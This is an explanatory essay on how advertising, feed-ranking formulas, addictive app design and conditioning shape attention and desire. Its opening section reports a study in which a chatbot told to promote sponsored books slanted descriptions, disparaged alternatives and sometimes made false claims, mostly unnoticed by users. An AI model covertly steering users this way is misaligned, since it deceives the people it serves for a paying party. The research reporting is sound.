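# How advertising, saturated media and AI systems shape attention and desire

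## Attention, desire and persuasion: the basic ideas

Advertising is paid communication meant to make people notice a product, cause or candidate, think well of it and act accordingly. It reaches people through posters, newspapers, broadcasts, search results and social media feeds, and its revenue pays for much of what they read and watch for free. Critics have long said that advertisers create the wants they claim to serve. Defenders reply that advertisers mostly tell people about things they would want anyway, or that people benefit from the advertisements themselves. The dispute now extends to AI systems, including the software that picks what each person sees online and chatbots, which can recommend a product during a conversation and answer objections to it.

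Someone who asks a bookseller, a search engine or a chatbot for something to read may come away wanting a novel whose publisher paid for the recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on this, in which 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one title from a catalogue of 5,495. A computer randomly marked one in five of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the rest. In the first experiment, one group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, another talked to a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and a third talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them to choose a sponsored book. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search page, 26.8% with the neutral chatbot and 61.2% with the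 persuading one.

### Four things that influence can change

The persuading chatbot used several methods at once. It wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, which gave that book a larger share of the user's attention (what they look at and think about). It added caveats and warnings to its descriptions of the other books and occasionally made a false claim for a sponsored one. Both methods bear on belief, which is what the user takes to be true. It also described sponsored books in superlatives and emotional language, which appeals to desire, or what the user wants. The user's behaviour is the choice they make at the end.

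Beliefs and desires play different roles in producing an action. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beliefs concern how things are and how an action would change them, while desires draw a person towards a state of things that does not exist yet. Not every tendency to act is a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of a tennis player who is prone to double-fault without wanting to.

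The 61.2% figure measures behaviour, so it doesn't show what happened in the readers' minds. A woman who picks the sponsored thriller may want a thriller more than she did ten minutes earlier. She may want the same thing as before but wrongly believe that this book provides it. Or she may not have looked properly at the alternatives.

Salvi and his colleagues tried to narrow this down by offering each person a dollar in place of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of people in each group kept the book, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people who had merely gone along with the chatbot should have taken the money more often. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because most people in every group took the dollar, and the groups would also have kept their books at similar rates if readers liked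 many of the books about equally and the chatbot only changed which one they picked. Chatbot users enjoyed the experience more than people who used the search page, but were no more confident that their book suited them.

Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot reported noticing any steering. When the researchers then explained what had happened and again offered a dollar in place of the book, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in that group and barely changed among users of the search page. It seems that a few readers had wanted the book partly because they believed the advice was impartial.

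### Reading the size of an effect

Researchers report these changes in different units, and it is easy to be misled by comparing them.

- A **percentage point** is the plain difference between two percentages. From 22.4% to 61.2% is a rise of 38.8 percentage points, though the rate itself nearly tripled.
- A **standard deviation** is the usual spread of answers in a group. If people's support for a policy has a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations moves the average by 3 points.
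- An **advertising elasticity** is the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in advertising. With an elasticity of 0.1, a firm that advertises 10% more sells about 1% more.

Economists use the same kind of ratio for prices. Demand is elastic when a small price rise drives many buyers away and inelastic when most of them keep buying.

The size of an effect in any of these units does not show whether it matters. A shift of 3 points on a scale is hard to notice in any one person but could still decide a close vote. A 38.8-point swing between two books makes very little difference to a reader who would have enjoyed both equally.

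A large effect on one outcome does not imply a large effect on another. The experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and actions. In one of them, a conversation with an AI system raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points over a comparison group. Support for the petition also rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and support for an organisation by 0.18. But the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. Conversations built around information were relatively more effective at changing people's opinions but had no such advantage in getting them to act, so a researcher who measured only opinions would have picked the wrong conversation for gathering signatures. For this reason, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested the two separately, comparing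 AI with professional canvassers first on changing minds and then on raising real money for charity. The AI did better on both, but the attitude results alone could not have shown that it would raise more money.

Evidence that people remember or like an advertisement is weak evidence that they will buy the product. Textbook models had people pass through fixed stages, such as learning about a product, then liking it, then buying it. If that were right, a change at an early stage would predict sales fairly well. Vakratsas and Ambler, in *How Advertising Works*, reviewed more than 250 articles and books and found little support for any fixed order in time. Valenti, Yildirim and colleagues, in *Advertising's sequence of effects on consumer mindset and sales*, later followed 178 brands of everyday goods over seven years to see how thoughts, feelings and experience carry the effect of advertising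 through to sales. They suggest that there may be a sequence, but that it differs between brands and product categories.

### Preference, persuasion and manipulation

A preference is a person's ranking of options, or what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls a subjective comparative evaluation. People express preferences in what they say and what they choose. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining them by choice alone, without reference to mental states. The main objection, which the book experiment illustrates, is that choices also depend on beliefs. If a student picks a law degree with a mistaken view of what it will lead to, her choice is a poor guide to what she wants from life.

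A preference can change because a person's beliefs change, as when someone stops preferring a car after reading its safety record. It can also change because their values or tastes change, as when a child who hated olives grows up to love them. Critics of advertising worry mostly about changes in values and tastes, but much of the evidence does not show which kind of change occurred.

People also have desires about their own desires, called second-order desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. People's choices are a poor record of these second-order desires. The smoker's purchases suggest that she prefers smoking, so a seller who goes by purchases alone will keep supplying her with something she wishes she did not want.

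Persuasion is any attempt, honest or dishonest, to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or by avoiding or exploiting their reasoning, though philosophers disagree about the exact boundary. A bookseller can persuade a customer by explaining why she loves a novel, but she would be manipulating the customer if she invented a prize for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) contrasts manipulation with both rational persuasion and coercion, and lists everyday tactics such as exaggerating the advantages of an option, nagging, and making someone feel guilty for preferring something else.

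### Three economic views of advertising

Economists came late to the subject, partly because their standard model assumed that buyers have fixed preferences and already know every price and quality, which would give them no reason to respond to an advertisement. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003), a survey of the field, sorts the explanations for why buyers do respond into three groups.

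The oldest view of advertising is that it is persuasive in a narrow sense: it changes tastes. Joan Robinson wrote in 1933 that advertising "plays upon [the customer's] mind with studied skill", and John Kenneth Galbraith later criticized the whole economy for creating wants. If this view is right, buyers who have grown attached to a brand will accept a higher price, so demand will become less elastic and prices will rise. New firms would also have to spend heavily to win over customers loyal to other brands, so fewer would enter the market and established firms would earn more.

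In 1928 Dorothea Braithwaite analysed what happens to buyers when a monopolist's advertising makes them want more of its product. If the right measure of their gain is what the product was worth to them before the advertising, then the extra units they buy are worth less to them than they pay. They gain overall only if the price falls enough to offset this loss. The price could fall, because a firm that sells more may produce more cheaply.

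The informative view gained ground in the 1960s, chiefly among economists associated with the University of Chicago. It holds that advertising saves buyers time in finding out who sells what, and for how much. Buyers who know about the alternatives can switch to a cheaper seller, so demand becomes more elastic, prices come under pressure and new firms can attract customers more easily. This view has difficulty explaining advertisements that contain no information. Phillip Nelson argued that the spending is itself informative. Extra sales are worth most to an efficient firm with a good product that people will buy again, so heavy advertising tends to come from firms worth buying from, and even a customer who responds without thinking does reasonably well. Richard Schmalensee objected that a shoddy product may be cheaper to make, so its maker could gain more from each extra sale and advertise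 more.

The third view is that people consume advertising along with the product. *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) treats the two as complements, goods that raise the demand for each other. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Murphy compares them to films and popcorn. In the formal model, a person's well-being is a fixed function U(A, X, Y), where A is the advertising she takes in, X is the amount she consumes of the advertised product, and Y is everything else. The essential assumption is that more A makes an additional unit of X worth more to her. For example, her underlying tastes stay the same after a campaign for running shoes, but she buys more of them because their glamorous image makes them better to own.

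Becker and Murphy's theory allows that many advertisements make people anxious, envious or guilty and still sell the product, much as a divorce lowers someone's well-being and increases their drinking. The theory therefore concedes more to critics of advertising than its reputation suggests. But when people like the advertising and it does not raise the price, the theory predicts that a monopolist will advertise too little, because it cannot collect payment for all the pleasure its advertisements give.

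All three views predict that successful advertising increases sales, so a rise in sales doesn't show which is right. Prices, profits and the entry of new firms are more useful evidence, but decades of research on them have produced mixed results. Comanor and Wilson found that American consumer-goods industries that advertised more had higher profits, as the persuasive view implies. Telser found only a very weak link between advertising and domination by a few large firms, and found that market shares were less stable where advertising was heavier. Both findings favour the informative view. Profitable firms also have more reason to advertise, so it is hard to tell whether advertising raises profits or profits lead to more advertising. Bagwell concludes that no single view holds in every setting.

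The complementary view is the hardest to test because its predictions depend on assumptions about what goes on in the buyer's mind. Becker and Murphy point to a well-known finding that people pay more attention to advertisements for a car after they have bought it. That fits their theory, but people seeking reassurance about an expensive purchase would do the same. Becker and Murphy disagree with Braithwaite mainly about how to measure the buyer's gain. She judged it by the buyer's tastes before the advertising, but they deny that the advertising changed those tastes, so they see nothing to correct for.

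### Attention and who pays for it

People have to notice an advertisement before it can inform them or change their tastes. In a 1971 talk, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon explained why this is difficult. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, he said, much as rabbits use up lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

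Simon concluded from this that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, in passages reprinted in the economics blog Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). He advised his friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. He argued that an information system helps only if it takes in more information than it passes on. The chatbot in the book experiment meets that standard because each search returned only five of the catalogue's 5,495 titles, which spared its user a great deal of reading. This filtering also gave whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions some influence over how she saw those five.

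Free media exist because advertisers will pay for scarce attention. A broadcaster attracts an audience with programmes and sells advertisers the chance to address it. Advertising is usually said to pay for the programmes, but Becker preferred to say that the programmes compensate viewers for the advertising. That would explain why broadcasters have to offer something enjoyable alongside commercials that people would not choose to watch. On this description, viewers trade attention to the advertisements for the programmes, and they can adjust how much attention they give. *An Empirical Analysis of Complementarities Between the Consumption of Goods and Advertisements* starts from the fact that people avoid advertisements by changing channel, clicking away from online video advertisements and throwing out direct mail unread.

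The description fits less well when people have no way to decline. Bagwell gives the example of an objectionable advertisement on the side of a passing bus. Pedestrians get no programme in return for seeing it. He compares this kind of advertising to pollution, which its producers may supply in excess because the people affected by it take no part in the transaction.

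## How advertising and media are designed and tested to get a response

Advertisers and media companies learn how to hold people's attention largely by trial and error. A company picks a response it can count, such as clicks, purchases or minutes watched. Its designers make several versions of an advertisement or page, show them to different people, keep whichever scores best and try to beat it with new versions. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns people to versions, as in a medical trial, so a large enough difference in scores almost certainly comes from the versions themselves.

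Comparing two versions of an advertisement requires many viewers. If 2% of viewers would click on one version and 2.2% on the other, a company has to show each version to about 80,000 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A large website can do this in an afternoon. But the test measures only clicks, so the company can't tell from it whether a headline won because it was clearer or because it left out the one fact the reader wanted.

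### Motivation research in the 1950s

Advertisers in the 1950s could rarely test on that scale, and some paid psychologists to suggest what might work. The best known was Ernest Dichter, who had trained in Vienna and ran the Institute for Motivational Research outside New York. Dichter thought that people often don't know why they buy things, or don't like to admit it, so he distrusted questionnaires. His interviewers got people to talk at length about a product, and he searched their answers for feelings that an advertisement could use. The journalist Vance Packard described these methods in *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), a bestseller that did much to spread fear of advertising.

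In a study for Chrysler, Dichter tried to explain why convertibles drew men into showrooms when most of the men bought sedans. He concluded that men saw the convertible as a mistress and the sedan as a wife. His institute later took credit for the success of the hardtop, a car that looked like a convertible but had a fixed roof. The institute may have deserved some of the credit, but buyers may simply have liked a sporty car that kept the rain out.

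Packard also describes a study much closer to an A/B test. Louis Cheskin's Color Research Institute gave women the same detergent in three different boxes to try for a few weeks. The women complained that the powder in the yellow box was too harsh and that the powder in the blue box left clothes looking dirty, and they mostly praised the powder in a box that combined the colours. This is decent evidence that packaging can change how people judge a product even while they are using it, but weak evidence about sales. Packard got many of his success stories from researchers who were selling their services, and he gave a chapter to doubts about whether their methods worked.

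### The auction behind an online advertisement

Online advertisers can bid for each viewer separately, without relying on theory. When someone opens a news page, software on the page sends a description of the empty advertising slot to an advertising exchange. The description usually includes the site, the type of device, a rough location and often an identifier that links the visitor to earlier browsing. The exchange passes this to programs that bid for advertisers. Each program estimates how likely the visitor is to click or buy, multiplies that by the value of the click or purchase, and bases its bid on the result. The exchange picks a winner, whose advertisement then loads. The auction typically takes less than a tenth of a second.

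For example, if a shoe shop makes $40 on each sale and a visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of buying after seeing its advertisement, the slot is worth up to 2 cents. If another visitor left a pair of boots in the shop's online basket yesterday, the program might estimate her chance at 1 in 100 and bid up to 40 cents. But she may have been about to buy the boots anyway. The program predicts who will buy after seeing the advertisement, and it is much harder to find out whether the advertisement caused the purchase.

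The platform uses the outcome of each auction to update its estimates for the next one. Advertisers also upload several versions of an advertisement and let the platform favour the ones that do best. This can make the comparison between versions unreliable, because the platform may show each version to the kind of person most likely to respond to it, and a version can then win because it had a more responsive audience.

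### How a feed scores posts

Social media companies make similar predictions about everything in the feed. Twitter's engineers defended the practice in a post for TensorFlow (2019), Google's machine-learning project. They wrote that when the best posts came first, users were more satisfied, had more conversations and were more likely to come back.

In March 2023 Twitter, now called X, released much of its ranking code and separately published the formula for scoring posts. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained it for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Machine-learning models predict the probability that a particular user will take each of several actions on a post. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

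score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

Posts with higher scores generally appear higher in a user's Twitter feed. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a profile visit and 13.5 for a reply. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a guide to the code, lists a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with.

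The table applies these weights to two imaginary posts, a photograph of someone's garden and a complaint about cyclists. The probabilities are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Garden: probability | Garden: points | Cyclists: probability | Cyclists: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Profile visit | 12 | 1% | 0.120 | 1% | 0.120 |
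| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 5% | 0.675 |
| Reply the author engages with | 75 | 0.2% | 0.150 | 1% | 0.750 |
| **Score** | | | **0.465** | | **1.570** |

The complaint scores more than three times as high, although this user is more than three times as likely to like the garden. The full formula also heavily penalizes posts predicted to draw negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested". A user annoyed by the complaint helps push such posts down by clicking that button, but helps push them up by writing an angry reply.

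The weights are a business decision, and the company can change them at any time. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted at the time that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets in the first version of the published file. Twitter soon halved that figure. Narayanan was pleased that the 2023 formula apparently ignored how long people pause over a post, because people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share. But JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to X's more recent ranking system, lists viewing time among the system's signals.

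X has since released newer code, in which a model based on its chatbot Grok makes the predictions. The score is still a weighted combination of those predictions. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that X has not published the training data or the final model. Without them, outsiders cannot use the release to check what the system does to real feeds.

### Features that keep people watching and bring them back

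Other features affect how long people stay and how often they return. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, which should raise watch time. Endless scrolling loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page, so there is no obvious place to stop. Both make continuing the default. When Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that teenagers would be able to turn off autoplay, it said they would then need "a deliberate action, like a tap or swipe" to see more.

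Notifications are meant to bring users back. An undated Facebook document discusses "School Blasts", mass notifications sent during the school day, as a way to gain more high-school users. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, included the document in its selection of court exhibits, *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026).

Unpredictable rewards are supposed to make people check their feeds more often. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that pigeons pecked fast and steadily when food arrived after an unpredictable number of pecks, and were slow to give up once the food stopped. Slot machines also pay out after an unpredictable number of plays. A person who refreshes a feed sometimes finds a message from a friend and often finds nothing of interest. A company can add to this uncertainty, for instance by holding back likes and delivering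 them in a batch, but some of it is unavoidable because friends post at irregular times. Skinner's results suggest why people might keep checking, but experiments on self-control are much better evidence of whether they check more than they want to.

### What company documents show about intent

Lawyers suing social media companies in the United States have obtained thousands of pages of internal documents. The clearest evidence of intent concerns the time people spend on the apps. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, produced an old email in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set a goal of increasing that time by 12% on Meta's apps. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) reports this as a goal for 2016, while Good Morning America reports it as a goal for three years.

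Zuckerberg testified that Meta had since dropped such goals. Lanier then showed the jury "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026, according to the Daily Journal. Zuckerberg denied that these were targets. But California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* quotes a 2022 performance review in which Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said his main goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens".

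Meta also wanted to attract users as tweens, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) quotes a 2018 company document: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens."

Some of the most quoted documents prove less than they seem to. In a 2020 chat, one Meta employee called Instagram a drug and a colleague joked that they were "basically pushers". The chat shows what two employees thought of the product, and they may well have been right, but it is not a plan. TikTok staff wrote in 2021 that compulsive use was "rampant", but their document called for better tools to help users manage their time. A YouTube slide with the line that the site "is built with the intention of being addictive" comes from a literature review and reports researchers' opinion.

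Meta's own 2019 study of teenagers' mental health reported that teenagers "can't switch off from Instagram even if they want to". They are like the smoker who wants not to want cigarettes. The study relied on what teenagers told the company, so it can't show how common the problem was or which feature caused it.

Zuckerberg answered that people use something more if it is valuable to them (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online*). That is often true, and a rise in time spent fits his explanation as well as it fits Lanier's. A company could try to distinguish between the two explanations by asking people later whether they were glad they had spent the time. In 2021, YouTube staff reviewing autoplay asked in their slides how the company measured well-being, and the answer on the slide was "we're not?"

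### The addictive-design trials

The documents about time are good evidence that Meta wanted people to stay longer. If a feature also increased watch time in an A/B test, that is good evidence that it kept them longer. Neither shows that the feature made anyone addicted or depressed, and the plaintiffs also have to prove harm.

In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman, Kaley, said that using Instagram and YouTube from childhood had left her with anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt accepted that she had struggled with her mental health but denied that Instagram was a substantial factor. He pointed to records of a turbulent home life, and Meta and Google both argued that she had used their apps to cope. Schmidt also told the jury that scientists disagree about whether social media addiction exists, according to Fortune (2026). Mosseri testified that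 he did not believe people could be clinically addicted to social media, and Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

On 25 March the jury found that both companies had designed their platforms negligently, known the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused Kaley substantial harm (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The damages came to $6 million. Both companies said they would appeal, and in June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*).

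The jury was judging what caused one woman's illness, not estimating how autoplay affects the average teenager. The wider research is mixed. Scientific American cites some studies that find an addictive effect roughly like that of gambling, and others in which moderate users report higher well-being than people who don't use social media. In a 2018 internal document, Meta staff acknowledged that Facebook use went along with lower well-being but added that the effect reversed when they followed people over time.

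Most of the later cases have ended without a verdict. State attorneys general took Meta to federal trial in Oakland on 18 August, and the case settled eight days later for up to about $18 billion over ten years. Users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., muted notifications during school hours and hidden like counts. Autoplay and the personalised feed stay on unless the teenager or a parent changes the setting. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, objected in The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026) that two hours of something harmful is still harmful, and that Meta should have been required to address what it recommends to teenagers. Meta argues that limits on its apps alone will send teenagers to other ones. About $5.3 billion of the settlement depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and making matching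 payments.

Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with two young plaintiffs in Los Angeles in early November, after jury selection had begun. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled with them. The next test trials there are due to start in March 2027, according to Novak Jones (2026) in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. A school district's case is also heading for trial in federal court. About 9,800 injury claims are pending against the four companies, according to Morris in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

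## How repetition and emotional association change what people like and want

The women who tried Louis Cheskin's detergent judged the same powder differently depending on its box, although the box told them nothing about the powder. Many advertisements give equally little information about the product. A poster may show only a logo, and a perfume commercial only a couple on a beach. If such advertisements make people want something, they do it without offering a reason, whereas chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information.

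### Mere exposure

People tend to like things more after repeated exposure to them, even when the exposure brings no reward. The psychologist Robert Zajonc named this the mere exposure effect in 1968. In one of his experiments, students saw invented words that they believed were Turkish, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. They then guessed whether each word meant something good or bad. The more often they had seen a word, the more positive they thought its meaning was.

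A common explanation is that people process familiar things more easily and take that ease as a sign that the things are good. The timing of the repetitions seems to matter. In *When twice is better than once*, people liked an item more on its second showing if other items had come in between. Showing it twice in a row had no effect, perhaps because people aren't surprised that something they just saw is easy to process.

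Too much repetition makes people like a thing less. A 2017 analysis of 268 exposure curves from 81 articles found that liking for images tends to rise, level off and then fall with repetition, but it did not find this pattern for sounds. Boredom is the usual explanation for the fall, and *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* adds that boredom may set in sooner with simple images, because people learn them faster. According to *Headlines win elections*, repetition reliably increases liking at about 10 showings, but the effect can reverse for some material at 30 or more. That study deliberately used 40 showings, where the effect was expected to be weakest, and still found that made-up news headlines changed how people voted.

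The evidence from advertisements themselves is thinner. *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect* tested images of a product beside a female model, and its 24 participants preferred the images they had already seen. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time, so this is modest support. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study of faces that found no effect. The researchers suggested that people may be reluctant to say they dislike a stranger's face. *Exposure Is Not Enough* reports that the effect can vanish when experimenters prevent people from consciously noticing the images, which counts against the view that repetition works best on people who aren't paying attention.

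Familiarity and liking go together in everyday life. *BRAND*, a database of people's ratings of brands, reports a correlation of 0.73 between the two, where 1 would be a perfect match, and presents this as support for mere exposure. But the correlation could be high even if repetition did very little, because people who like a brand keep buying it and so become more familiar with it, and companies with popular products can afford more advertising.

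### Evaluative conditioning

An advertiser can also show a product together with something people already enjoy, as perfume commercials do. Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much people like something after it has appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2023), in *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*, give the example of an unfamiliar soda brand that people like better after seeing it with a pleasant picture.

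Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues combined 214 studies in *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans* (2010) and found an average effect on liking of 0.52 standard deviations. Results varied widely, and about 70% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The effect was also weaker if people later saw the item on its own. That ought to worry advertisers, since shoppers mostly see a perfume on a shelf, without the beach from its advertisement.

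Hofmann and his colleagues found stronger effects in people who had noticed which things appeared together. But much of the fear of advertising depends on the possibility that associations form in people who don't notice the pairings. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment that Michael Olson and Russell Fazio published in 2001. Participants played the role of a security guard, watching a stream of words and pictures and pressing a key whenever a particular target appeared. Among the items they were supposed to ignore, one cartoon character always appeared with positive words and images, and another always appeared with negative ones. Participants came to prefer the character paired with positive items, even if they could not describe the pairings afterwards.

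*Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* (Moran, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 1,478 people in 12 laboratories. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance and consulted Olson and Fazio on the design. The result depended on which participants they counted as unaware.

| How the researchers identified people who had noticed | Share excluded | Effect in everyone else |
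|---|---|---|
| Described both pairings correctly, unprompted (Olson and Fazio's test) | 9.2% | 0.12 |
| Mentioned any systematic pairing, unprompted | 31.9% | 0.05 |
| Said, when asked, that the pairings had happened | 48.9% | 0.03 |
| Also identified which character was which | 28.3% | 0.05 |

Only the effect of 0.12 standard deviations was distinguishable from zero. Olson and Fazio reasonably considered this a successful replication, because it came from the test they had originally used. Some of their co-authors concluded the opposite. The statistics could not settle the disagreement because the differences between the four results were small enough to be due to chance.

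Seven of the collaborators later reanalyzed the data in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task* (Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues, 2022). They pointed out that Olson and Fazio's test counted people as unaware even if they had spotted one of the two pairings. When they separated these partly aware people from the fully unaware, the partly aware group accounted for the effect. They also found that the awareness tests were unreliable, and people can forget what they noticed before the experiment ends.

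A cleaner method is to stop people from noticing the pairing. Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017), in *Subliminal influence on preferences*, paired images with sounds and varied how long each image stayed on the screen. In two experiments, the pairing changed how much people liked images shown for a full second, but not images flashed very briefly. Conditioning probably works only when people notice the pairing, or at least nobody has convincingly shown otherwise.

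Noticing the pairing does not necessarily protect a viewer from its effect. She can see that the perfume commercial is set on a beach and still not realise that the beach has changed her opinion of the perfume. Some psychologists think that people in these experiments are drawing a kind of conclusion, such as "this brand goes with good things". If so, conditioning is closer to ordinary persuasion than its name suggests, although the argument behind it is very poor.

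### Wanting and liking

Experiments on exposure and conditioning mostly measure how much people like something, but advertisers need people to want it, which is not quite the same. In the 1980s most neuroscientists, including Kent Berridge, thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of a reward. Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that his own experiments on food and the brains of rats forced him to change his mind.

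Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, so researchers can judge a rat's enjoyment from its face. Raising a rat's dopamine makes it run more eagerly towards sweet food and eat more of it, while blocking dopamine makes it put in less effort. But *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* explains that neither change reliably affects how much the rat appears to enjoy the taste. Similarly, in studies of people, blocking dopamine reduced how much more of a food or drug they said they wanted, but not how much pleasure they said it gave them.

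Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson therefore separate liking, the pleasure a thing gives, from "wanting", a pull towards something, often set off by a cue such as the smell of coffee. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that they use the quotation marks because "wanting" needs no conscious goal, unlike wanting to learn Italian. The strength of "wanting" depends on what a person has learned to associate with the cue and on the current state of her dopamine system, according to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*.

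Robinson and Berridge used the distinction between liking and wanting to explain addiction. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system oversensitive to the drug and to reminders of it. An addict can then crave a drug long after it has stopped giving pleasure. This is one way someone could come to want cigarettes while wishing not to.

Berridge's experiments give critics of social media some support. Mark Zuckerberg's argument that people use something more if it is valuable to them assumes that use is a good guide to value. The experiments show that this assumption can be wrong, but not that it is wrong for Instagram. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, wanting and liking should generally rise and fall together, with addiction as the most prominent exception. Edmund Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*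 that when they separate, the cause is often artificial interference with the dopamine system or a condition such as cocaine addiction.

Dopamine release alone doesn't show that an app is addictive. A notification may trigger an urge to look at a phone, but a dinner bell can also trigger an urge to eat, and the person may enjoy the meal. To show that a feature creates wanting without liking, researchers would need to measure use and enjoyment separately and find that the feature increased use but not enjoyment.

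Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) flashed smiling or frowning faces too briefly for participants to notice. After the smiles, thirsty participants poured and drank more of a soft drink, and in a second study they were willing to pay more for it. Their reported feelings did not change. A follow-up, *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, also found that people drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, with no change in their mood or in their ratings of the drink. Both results suggest that a cue can affect consumption without making it more enjoyable. However, according to the follow-up, it would take much larger samples to show that feelings stayed the same.

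### Brands and taste

A brand can change how much people enjoy a product as well as how much they want it. *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* describes a 2004 study in which Samuel McClure and colleagues gave cola to people who said they preferred either Coke or Pepsi. When people tasted the drinks blind, their choices were not significantly related to their stated preferences. Telling them that a drink was Coke made them favour it more and increased activity in the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, and in part of the prefrontal cortex. Naming Pepsi had no such effect. In a later study, the Coke label did not change the preferences of patients with damage to a different part of the prefrontal cortex.

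The study is famous for its brain scans, but its tasting results are more useful. They suggest that many people who call themselves Coke drinkers are loyal to something other than the flavour. They don't show that advertising created the loyalty, since a Coke label may remind one person of a commercial and another of birthday parties.

Kühn and Gallinat (2013), in *Does Taste Matter*, served people the same mixture of colas under different brand names. The drink produced more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, when it followed a strong brand name. The difference was larger in people who rarely drank cola, who may have relied more on the name because they knew the taste less well.

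Young children respond to packaging too. *Children's Exposure to Television Food Advertising Contributes to Strong Brand Attachments* reports an American study in which 63 children aged 3 to 5 preferred the taste of food and drink in McDonald's packaging to that of identical items in plain packaging. *The impact on dietary outcomes of licensed and brand equity characters* describes a study in which 40 children gave higher taste ratings to crackers and fruit snacks with Shrek, Dora the Explorer or Scooby-Doo on the packet. But the same review also reports that a four-minute online game promoting an unfamiliar brand of sweets did not change how 156 older children rated the taste.

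Packaging can also make healthier food more appealing. Enax, Weber and colleagues (2015), in *Food packaging cues influence taste perception and increase effort provision*, gave 179 schoolchildren the same snack of yogurt, cereal and fruit in three different packages. The packaging affected how good the children thought the snack tasted and how much effort they would make to get it. Effort is a better sign of wanting than a rating, because the child has to work for the snack.

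Whether branding makes children eat more is less clear. *Impact of food, beverage, and alcohol brand marketing on consumptive behaviors* found that children generally preferred branded food in experiments. Of the two studies that measured how much they ate, one found that branded packaging increased eating among girls but not boys, and the other found no overall difference.

### Subliminal advertising

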